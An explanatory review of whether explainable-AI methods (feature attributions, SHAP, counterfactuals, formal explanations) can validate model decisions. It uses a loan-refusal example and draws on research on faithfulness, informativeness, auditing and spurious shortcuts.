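# Using explanations to validate AI decisions when models are complex or data are sensitive

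## What it means to validate a decision by explaining it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced its output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for such explanations to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a component for explaining its advice, and links the current label to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Demand grew as lenders, hospitals and courts adopted models that nobody can read line by line. One reason people want explanations of such models is to check their decisions. If someone can see why a model decided as it did, perhaps they can tell whether the decision was sound.

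For example, a lender might train a neural network on the records of its past borrowers. For each new applicant, the network takes in thirty facts (income, existing debts, time in the current job, missed payments, postcode and so on) and estimates the probability of default. The lender refuses anyone above 0.15, so it turns down an applicant whose estimate is 0.18. The applicant, the loan officer who has to tell her, the lender's risk team and the financial regulator all want to know why, each for their own reasons. Any of them who uses the explanation to judge whether the decision was sound is a checker.

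### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, in this field, is an account of why a model produced a given output, or of how it behaves in general. Researchers call an account of one output local and an account of the whole model global. The main kinds look like this in the loan case:

- A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output: starting from the average applicant's 0.08, her short time in the job adds 0.05, her debts add 0.04, a missed payment adds 0.03, and her income takes off 0.02.
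- A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision: with a monthly income of $3,100 instead of $2,800, she would have got the loan.
- An influential training example is a record in the training data that did much to shape the output: a past borrower with a similar job history who defaulted.
- A simplified surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates the complex one: a short decision tree that reproduces most of the network's refusals, hers among them.
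- Stated reasoning is text that a language model writes about its own answer: if the lender used one, a paragraph that puts the refusal down to unstable employment.
- An account of internal workings describes what parts of the model computed: a group of units inside the network responds to irregular income, and it pushed her score up.

How far a checker can rely on an attribution method's scores depends partly on how the method computes them. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, divide these methods into perturbation methods and gradient methods. Perturbation methods alter or mask inputs and measure how the output changes. The popular LIME method makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear model to the results. Other perturbation methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game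 theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, the prediction is the winnings, and each input's share is its average contribution across the possible line-ups of the others. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so in practice software such as SHAP approximates the shares. Gradient methods are usually much faster. They compute how steeply the output changes as each input changes or, in the case of DeepLIFT, how far each unit's activity departs from its activity on a neutral reference input.

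Attributions, counterfactuals and surrogates are usually post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a one-page scorecard whose own rules serve as the explanation. Some researchers want only interpretable models used for critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues see a trade-off, because the simpler models may perform less well.

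### Validation and its neighbours

Engineers use "validation" in more than one sense. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts definitions in which validation means checking a system against specified requirements, and fitness for purpose appears only under testing. For the loan refusal, it is more useful to define verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as gathering evidence that the system is fit for its intended use. If the specification calls for refusing everyone above 0.15, an engineer can verify that the software does so, but the 0.18 may still be nonsense.

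Performance testing is one source of evidence for validation. The lender sets aside some past loans, runs the network on them and counts how often it was right. The result is an average over a group, so it doesn't show whether the network was wrong about this particular applicant. The test data also come only from people the lender once accepted, because it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid.

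Building trust differs from validation, but the two are easy to confuse because the same chart can serve both. Martens and colleagues count wider acceptance of a system among the purposes of explanation, alongside revealing erroneous reasoning so that someone can correct it. An explanation can achieve wide acceptance while hiding the error. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may offer little evidence that the prediction is dependable. The terms for this distinction are plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed.

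### Who asks, and what for

McDermid and colleagues, who work on the safety of critical systems, list eight classes of people and organizations that may want an explanation, and six purposes it may serve: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Much of their scheme applies to the loan roughly as follows.

| Who asks | In the loan case | Purpose | Kind and timing |
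|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Financial supervisor deciding whether to allow the network | Confidence, compliance | Global, before deployment |
| Service provider | The lender | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Global, before deployment |
| Expert user | Loan officer | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | Local and global, at the time of the decision |
| Prediction-recipient | The applicant | Challenge | Local, at the time or afterwards |
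| Investigator | Ombudsman looking into a run of complaints | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | Local and global, afterwards |

The remaining classes are end users (people who operate a system and also bear its effects, such as drivers), lawyers and courts, and insurers. The scheme is based on its makers' experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical work to confirm it, so it is more useful as a way to organize the subject than as a finding. It makes clear that an explanation that serves one checker can be useless to another. For example, the counterfactual about $3,100 gives the applicant something to contest or act on, but it gives the regulator almost no information about the other forty thousand people who applied that year.

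Not every purpose on the list is validation. A loan officer who wants to know when to overrule the network is seeking control, whereas an applicant who suspects a mistake is trying to validate the decision.

### The argument in five premises

Using an explanation to validate a decision amounts to an argument:

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It contains enough to expose the faults that matter.
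3. The checker can recognise a fault in it.
4. The checker may see it.
5. The checker judges it by the right standard.

Therefore, if the checker examines the explanation and finds no fault, that is evidence that the decision was sound.

Each of the five can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and any one can fail while the others hold. Martens and colleagues give examples of bad explanations from credit scoring that fit the first four. The first explanation is untrue of the model because it cites employment stability, which the model never used. In the second, a lender gives an applicant a truthful counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size but withholds the one that shows the most important fault, that she would have got the loan had she been a man. The third is a SHAP chart given to a lay applicant who does not know how to read it. The fourth is a counterfactual that names an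 income threshold the bank regards as proprietary, which gives the bank a reason not to show it.

The last premise can also fail in another way. Suppose the network raises the applicant's score because people in her postcode have defaulted more often than average. The attribution is faithful, complete and readable, and the risk team approves it because the pattern in the data is real. But a real pattern does not settle whether it is lawful or fair for a lender to refuse someone because of her neighbours' defaults. XAI methods are descriptive, according to McDermid and colleagues. The good reasons that would justify a decision to the person it affects have to come from the people who chose the data and built the model.

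It is easier to use an explanation to condemn a decision than to clear it. Clearing a decision requires all five premises, and the second is especially demanding because the checker has to believe that a serious fault would have shown up. But one faithful counterfactual in which changing the applicant's sex gets her the loan is enough to condemn the decision, whatever else the explanation leaves out.

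### Whether testing is enough

Explaining the network's decisions would not be worth the effort if the lender could test the network well. Medicine offers support for this objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without a settled account of why it works. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have done real damage. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. On this view, a drug or a model should be judged by whether it works for a stated use. Requiring models to be explainable then harms patients if the explainable model is less accurate, because some of them go undiagnosed.

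A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated asthmatic patients as lower risk than the general population because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read, and whose weight for asthma they could correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about what happens to asthmatics under standard care. In their view, the error would be using it to decide who needs that care, and the remedy is to state the intended use and test for it. This is fair, but someone still has to notice the mismatch between what the network predicts and how it will be used, and its predictions would have looked correct when tested on ordinary hospital records.

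In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people expect of them. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to those goals, where external validation means testing on data from places that supplied none of the training data, and they caution against requiring explainability. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a model and make teams of clinician and AI more accurate. This is an empirical claim, and it concerns how people use explanations more than what tests can establish.

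The case for testing also depends on which tests developers run. Oakden-Rayner (2022), who co-wrote the "false hope" paper, calls the randomised clinical trial the gold standard in the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, but notes that trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, and that the US regulator let low- and medium-risk systems go on sale without them. American screening programmes widely adopted an older generation of breast cancer detection software in the 1990s and 2000s on the strength of good pre-clinical results, but the clinical benefit never came. So, at least as of 2021, few systems had undergone the tests that would do most to make explanation unnecessary.

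Supporters of explanation reply that a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. The best-known illustration dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks the same way. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly in this data. The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

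The team then used explanations to find out what the networks had learned. Saliency maps, which are feature attributions for the regions of an image, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, and the markers that show which side of the body is left or right. A second method trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. The generator changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers. In a final experiment, giving an image the kind of marker more common among the positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size did. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) published the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

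The preprint concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. An ordinary external test showed that something was wrong before any saliency map did; the maps then identified possible shortcuts, and the swapping experiment confirmed one of them. A stronger argument for explanation is that some shortcuts work across datasets. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the telltale difference in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. A model that relied on cues like these could pass an external test as well. Explanation was easier to use here because anyone can recognise a letter in the corner of an X-ray as medically irrelevant once a map highlights it, and because the researchers had direct access to the networks and the images.

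McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that predict when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracies, 86.5% and 87.1%, were too close to distinguish them. DeepLIFT attributions showed that the slightly less accurate network put almost no weight on ethnicity, gender or age and a good deal on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other gave age and gender more importance. This difference is a reason to examine the second network more closely, but, as the paper points out, it does not prove that the first is fairer, because removing a model's direct use of a characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias.

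A lender can make the same mistake as the X-ray researchers. Suppose it once bought a smaller bank whose customers defaulted often, and whose forms had no space for a second phone number. A network trained on the pooled records may learn to treat a missing number as a sign of risk. Test loans from the same pool have the same pattern, so the network looks accurate even though it penalizes applicants who own only one phone. An attribution that gives a high score to a blank phone field would at least prompt someone in the risk team to check.

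### Opaque models and opaque data

Large models and sensitive data both make explanation harder, but at different points in the argument. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which helps to separate the two problems. It treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to the customer and clear to the programmer. In one of its examples, a bank refuses a customer a credit card. Under shallow opacity, the customer does not know why, but the bank knows or could find out. Under standard opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know either, because training produced patterns that nobody wrote down. Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal, not the depth of a neural network. Nobody can say in advance what future methods, or a combination with another dataset, will bring out.

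The size of a model causes problems through standard opacity. A checker cannot read millions or billions of learned numbers, so any explanation short enough to read has to approximate the model, which makes the explanation's accuracy doubtful, and has to omit details, which may include the fault. It may also be too technical for the person who needs it. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the reasoning of medical systems already in clinical use as opaque to everyone involved, including their developers.

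Secrecy can undermine the fourth premise, that the checker is allowed to see the explanation. The lender's risk team might have a perfect explanation of the refusal and still be unable to show it to the applicant, either because it reveals the lender's methods (shallow opacity, which the lender chooses) or because it draws on other people's records. Deep opacity makes the second problem worse, since the lender cannot be sure what a harmless-looking explanation will disclose when combined with other information. Müller claims that no effort could remove this uncertainty, which seems too strong. The same chapter describes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an organisation releases, and this limit holds even against attacks not yet invented. His claim fits better where an organisation has released data without such protection.

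The two difficulties also make each other harder to solve, because a fuller explanation is less likely to miss a fault but usually discloses more. For example, showing the refused applicant the past borrower whose default counted most against her would help her understand how the network reached 0.18, but it would also reveal that borrower's credit history.

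## Whether an explanation is faithful and says enough

Someone who uses an explanation to check an AI decision needs it to be true of the model and to contain enough to expose a serious fault. Researchers can study both conditions without human readers, either by applying explanation methods to models whose workings they already know or by proving what a given kind of explanation can reveal. The results are mostly unfavorable to the popular post-hoc methods, though several of these results depend on conditions that a developer could change.

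### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation's faithfulness is independent of its plausibility and of whether the decision was correct. The lender whose network learned to treat a missing second phone number as a sign of risk could explain a refusal by citing "unstable employment", which would be plausible but unfaithful. "She left a phone field blank" would be faithful, though a loan officer might well dismiss it as a software glitch. Neither explanation would show whether the applicant would have repaid. She may later default elsewhere for reasons unrelated to phones, in which case the lender made the right decision for a bad reason.

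A checker who distrusts explanations because they look odd will reject some of the most useful ones. Researchers who evaluate explanation methods can make the same mistake. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, points out that nobody knows the true attribution on real data, so people often judge a method by whether experts find its output sensible or whether other methods agree with it. This is circular, since experts tend to approve of what they expected and several methods can share a bias.

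Some tests of faithfulness avoid circular reasoning. One test scrambles the numbers a network has learned and then generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it never depended on what the network learned. Another test deletes the inputs with the highest scores, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. The most direct test is to build a case with a known answer, for example by planting a shortcut in the training data. Passing any one of these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can change when the network does and still misrepresent how the network works.

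### What a Shapley value leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can omit what a checker needs to know, as a model with two inputs can show. Suppose the lender's model uses only whether an applicant has other debts and whether she has made late payments. It puts the risk of default at 10% for people with neither, 20% for other debts alone, 30% for late payments alone and 60% for both. An applicant with both wants to know how much each contributed to her 60%.

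The Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. With two inputs, both weights are one half, so the formula averages over the two orders in which the facts could arrive. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 30 if it comes after late payments (from 30 to 60), which averages to 20. Late payments add 20 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, which averages to 30. Together the two scores make up the 50 points between 10% and 60%, as Shapley values always do.

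A different model could produce the same chart for the applicant with both debts and late payments. If it puts the risk at 10% for an applicant with neither, 30% with debts only, 40% with late payments only and 60% with both, then debt adds 20 points in either order and late payments add 30, as before. But the two models can lead to different decisions for other applicants. If the lender refuses anyone above 25%, an applicant with debts and no late payments gets a loan under the original model, which puts her risk at 20%, and is refused under the new one, which puts it at 30%. A checker who has seen only the chart cannot tell which model the lender uses.

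The original model could be called compounding, because debt and late payments together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The new model is additive. Most people would read "debt: +20 points" as meaning that debt raises anyone's risk by 20 points, which is true of the additive model but not the compounding one. Many other models also fit the chart, which stays the same whenever the risk for late payments alone is 10 points above the risk for debt alone. For example, a model could assign a risk of 0% for debt alone and 10% for late payments alone. Debt by itself would then lower an applicant's risk from 10% to 0%, but its score would still be +20.

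The chart in this example was calculated exactly and without manipulation, but it fixes only three facts about the model's four outputs: the starting point, the end point and one difference. The gap between the number of outputs and the number of facts grows quickly with more inputs. For the lender's real network, thirty scores summarise the model's behaviour on more than a billion subsets of its inputs.

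### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* from the conjecture that a decision function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple. To prove a version of it, they need a definition of "useful" that requires more than faithfulness, because an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but teaches nobody anything.

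Their definition follows what a checker can rule out. She begins with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. When she sees the applicant's score, she strikes out every function that would have given a different score. When she sees the explanation, she strikes out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is non-trivial if this last step removes at least one function. It is informative if it leaves a set with a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a set of functions is:

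Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To calculate this value, one draws n random applicants x₁ to xₙ, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and measures how well the best-fitting function in F matches those labels, then averages the result over many draws. A set that can match any labels gets the highest value, and a set with only one function gets zero. So an informative explanation leaves the checker with fewer possibilities for how the model treats other people.

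Decision trees show that an explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. A tree gives the same output throughout each box of its input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a checker learns that the gradient is zero at this applicant's input, they can rule out only the trees with a boundary running exactly through that point. This makes the explanation non-trivial, but it is uninformative because the remaining trees are as flexible as the full set.

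Most of the popular methods are uninformative to a checker who knows very little about the model in advance. Anyone can alter a smooth function within a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant to give it any chosen gradient there, without changing its output for anyone else in a sample. SHAP uses the model's behaviour across the whole population, but its scores for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for points that share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other people using boxes so small that they avoid all those points, so it can treat those people in any way without changing her SHAP scores.

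| Explanation | Uninformative if the checker knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a smooth function | the gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule that covers the applicant and usually gives her result) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
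| Counterfactual from a local search | a smooth function or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the function's steepness does and the checker also sees the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | (no such case among those studied) | the model is a smooth function or a tree of any depth |

The table contains two kinds of repair: the developer can vouch for some property of the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output changes, or supply a fuller explanation. A rule like "we refuse everyone with under a year in the job and more than $10,000 of debt, without exception" is informative whatever the model is, because it determines the decision for a meaningful share of the population. The nearest counterfactual, meaning the closest point with a different outcome, is also informative, because everyone closer to the applicant than that point must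 get the same decision as she did. But practical software finds some nearby point with a different outcome and doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. A developer can also attach a stability guarantee to a gradient explanation by stating a limit on how fast the explanation changes within a given radius of the applicant.

The negative theorem does not cover the two-input loan example, because the chart there rules out every model in which the two middle risks differ by anything other than 10 points. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, which is close to the loan case. So an explanation can be informative in their sense without answering the checker's question. She could answer it if she also knew that the model was additive, because she could then work out all four risks from the chart.

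A trained network is not an arbitrary function. One that does well on new data probably doesn't give very different results for similar applicants, so the theorem's worst cases may never occur. But the checker needs a reason to believe this about the particular network she is checking, and the explanation can't give her one. It is also unclear how much smoothness would be enough. The theory gives only a yes or a no, and measuring the amount of information remains future work.

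Another objection is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, so it shouldn't be expected to reveal anything about other people. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods already probe the model elsewhere to compute their output, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated points. The objection has some force when the checker wants to condemn a decision. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have got the loan had she been a man, it may be uninformative by the formal definition, because it leaves open how the model treats nearly everyone else, but it still proves that her sex affected the decision. The theorem matters far more when the checker wants to clear a model, because she is then inferring from an innocent-looking explanation that the model does nothing objectionable in cases she can't see. Collecting more explanations doesn't justify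 that inference, because even a thousand explanations are uninformative together if each one is uninformative.

### Auditing explanations from outside

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could catch a lender that makes up its explanations. Their auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their decisions and explanations. The auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each, and has no other access to the model.

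They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant together with a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside it. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor then picks a tolerance γ, say 10%, and estimates the explainability loss:

L_γ = probability that a random applicant's explanation has a local loss of γ or more

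The definition uses a threshold because the average local loss could be the same for a lender that gives a few people terrible explanations and one that gives everyone mediocre ones.

To estimate a local loss, the auditor needs to see other people from the same region. If the region holds 1% of applicants, the forty thousand decisions the lender makes in a year will include about four hundred of them. If it holds one in a million, those decisions will probably include nobody except the applicant herself, and a rule that the lender invented will look the same as a real one. The smallest share of the population that any region holds is called the explainer's locality, λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of decisions an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. For any auditing procedure, there is some model and explainer for which a smaller sample leads to a wrong estimate at least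 a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the final estimate. With regions of 1%, a tolerance of 10% and permitted errors of 0.1, this comes to the order of a million decisions.

Regions can be far smaller than 1% when there are many inputs. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any explanation that draws a flat boundary inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of the ball's population wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the whole population, where d is the number of inputs. For thirty inputs, that is less than one person in sixty trillion. The example is deliberately difficult,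 and loan data need not resemble it. According to the paper, anchors can be auditable on tables with few inputs, but the problem is likely to be typical of images, where a saliency map for one picture implies almost nothing about any other natural picture.

The result does not cover Shapley-based methods, because SHAP scores don't come with a region or a rule that an auditor could test. Passing the audit also would not make an explanation trustworthy, since a lender's explanations could match its model closely within each region and still mislead people in some other way. As a remedy, the paper proposes an auditor with privileged access to the model.

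Together with the theorem on informativeness, this means the main question is how large a region the explanation covers. A checker learns more from an explanation that covers many people and can test it more easily. But complicated models rarely behave simply over a large region, so a short rule that covers many people will often be wrong about some of them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the same doubt experimentally in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image, and they asked whether explanations could alert her. The design is still instructive, but the numerical results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were image classifiers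 ranging from a few layers to the fifty-layer ResNet-50.

The team planted one of three shortcuts in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For instance, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. To confirm that the network had learned this shortcut, they added the tag to images that it had assigned to other classes and measured how often it switched to "pre-puberty". They classified a network as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. The team repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

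They then compared the maps from four attribution methods using a measure of visual similarity. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. When a spurious bone-age network was given a tagged X-ray, its maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The methods could therefore find a visible shortcut when it was present in the image, but they did badly with the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

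False alarms were a serious problem because maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the tag-only ideal, scoring 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method came closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A checker therefore can't conclude that a network uses a tag just because the map highlights it. That is why the swapping experiment in the COVID-19 study, which changed the markers and measured the effect on the output, was so important.

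To represent the unsuspecting engineer's situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared spurious and normal networks on images without any tag. If the networks' maps looked alike, she would have no warning. They conclude that the methods fail here, but their numbers fit this conclusion poorly. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. A better argument for their conclusion is that the engineer has no normal network to compare hers with, and a map of an untagged image has no tag to highlight. But a hospital that tags its X-rays would presumably have some tagged ones for her to inspect, so this condition is harsher than many real audits.

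Other kinds of explanation did little better. One method measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of examples. When given the tag and the stripes as concepts, it detected them with fewer false alarms than the maps. But it missed the blur, and it cannot detect a concept that nobody thought to supply. Ranking the most influential training images also helped only if someone already knew which images to look at. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the spurious networks with any of the methods.

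Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, some of them employees of an AI company, replied the same year in a workshop paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They showed that the similarity measure can be nearly meaningless. On a toy task with small drawings of hearts and ovals, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They proposed using a classifier to check explanations instead. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple drawings and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that had no shortcut and came from unaffected classes, where people could see nothing unusual in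 the maps.

So the maps contained evidence of the fault that human readers could not see. This corrects the earlier paper but is less useful for validation than it sounds, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately corrupted with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A lender that knew its model's shortcut well enough to reproduce it in other networks would not need the maps to find it.

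### Testing methods against a known answer

Attribution methods have not converged since then. Katakam, of the credit company Credit Karma, tested five of them on artificial tabular data with twenty inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome. A formula generated the data, so every record has a "true" attribution. One of the five methods is Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG, which filters out directions in which the network's output rarely varies. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true attribution, followed by the share of the total score that went to irrelevant inputs. Spreading the score evenly across all inputs would put 70% to 75% on irrelevant ones.

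| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |

LIME performs well when the true relationship is linear, because it fits a linear model, and poorly otherwise. SHAP assigned about half of its total score to irrelevant inputs when the outcome depended on interactions between inputs, as default risk does in the compounding loan model.

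These figures need a good deal of caution, partly because the winning method belongs to the benchmark's sole author. Another reason is that the true attributions come from the formula behind the data, while the explanations describe a network trained on that data. If the network wrongly learned to use an irrelevant input, a faithful explanation would show this and score lower. This could have happened on the two harder tasks, because the networks fitted every training label, including the random errors that the benchmark adds. The benchmark leaves out the records that the network got wrong, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the two harder tasks, the true attribution is also an input multiplied by a gradient, which may favour methods that work the same way.

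Katakam also ran the delete-and-retrain test on two real datasets, one of census incomes and one of 30,000 credit card customers. All five methods performed almost equally. But the test averages the scores over many people before ranking the inputs, so it measures whether a method finds the inputs that matter in general. A method could pass it and still give a particular applicant the wrong reasons.

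### Stating the assumptions

Defenders of attribution can reply that many of these failures come from misreading the scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should publish theirs. They identify five choices that users rarely see: what counts as an absent input, the reference point the method compares against, the path from there to the actual input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and the quantity passed back through the network's layers. Differences in these choices help explain why methods disagree. In earlier work cited by the survey, Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

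The compounding loan model shows how much these choices affect the scores. The scores of 20 and 30 used a person with neither problem as the reference. If the lender instead uses its past applicants, and half of them had neither problem and half had both, their average risk is 35%, which leaves only 25 points to divide. One common approach fills in an absent input with random values from the population, regardless of the applicant's other facts. It gives debt 10 points and late payments 15. Another approach uses values from people who share the applicant's known facts. Because everyone with debts also has late payments and vice versa, either fact implies the other, and each gets 12.5 points. All three sets of scores are calculated correctly for the same model and applicant.

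Another weakness of random filling is that it runs the model on kinds of people who don't exist in this population, such as those with debts and no late payments. Suppose the lender changes the model's risk from 20% to 5% for one non-existent group and from 30% to 55% for the other. Every actual applicant gets the same decision as before, but the score for debt falls from 10 to zero and the score for late payments rises to 25. Günther and colleagues use the same mechanism to construct a case in which SHAP is uninformative even on a simple grid.

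A full description of the method would let a checker interpret the scores correctly and, if she can query the model, recompute them. It would not help her distinguish the compounding model from the additive one, because both give the same scores with the same reference point. To tell them apart, she needs a statement about the model itself and some way to confirm it.

### Explanations with guarantees

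Formal explanation methods offer proof instead of scores. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes the two main types. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they were allowed to vary.

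Abductive and contrastive explanations do distinguish the two loan models. For the applicant with both problems and a cut-off of 25%, late payments are both the abductive and the contrastive explanation under the compounding model. They guarantee a refusal (30% without debt, 60% with it), while debt alone does not (20%). Under the additive model, either problem alone guarantees a refusal, so debt and late payments are separate abductive explanations. The only contrastive explanation contains both, because she would have to fix both to get the loan. A checker who saw the complete set of formal explanations would know at once how each model treats someone with debts alone.

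She does need the complete set, because a lender that may choose among several valid explanations can show one that mentions only income and withhold another that mentions sex. Cuartas Granada and colleagues avoid this by computing every valid explanation and reporting how often each input appears. In the compounding model, late payments appear in every abductive explanation and debt in none, while in the additive model each appears in half of them.

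A guarantee takes a lot of computation to check because it covers every possible value of the inputs left free, including combinations that no real person has. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, and checking a single choice by brute force means running the model on more than 33 million combinations of the rest. Inputs such as sums of money have far more than two possible values, which makes the number of combinations larger still. Practical methods reason about the model's structure instead of trying every case, and how well that works depends on the model. The paper reports that its method scales well for finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. This is not evidence that the method would work for a large neural network, where proving something about all possible inputs is much harder.

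### Models that need no separate explanation

The most radical reply is to stop using models that need post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for this in 2019, arguing that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). If the model is a scorecard, it is its own explanation, so the explanation must be faithful. A checker can also see how the model would treat other people. For example, anyone who sees the compounding model written out as four percentages knows that an applicant with debts alone gets a loan.

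The theorem on informativeness gives this position some support, since it implies that the models for which local explanations work are already simple in some respect. But these models need not be simple enough for a person to read. According to Günther and colleagues, researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose outputs change only gradually, and nobody could read such a classifier the way they read a scorecard. A lender might therefore keep its network and constrain it so that explanations of it are informative.

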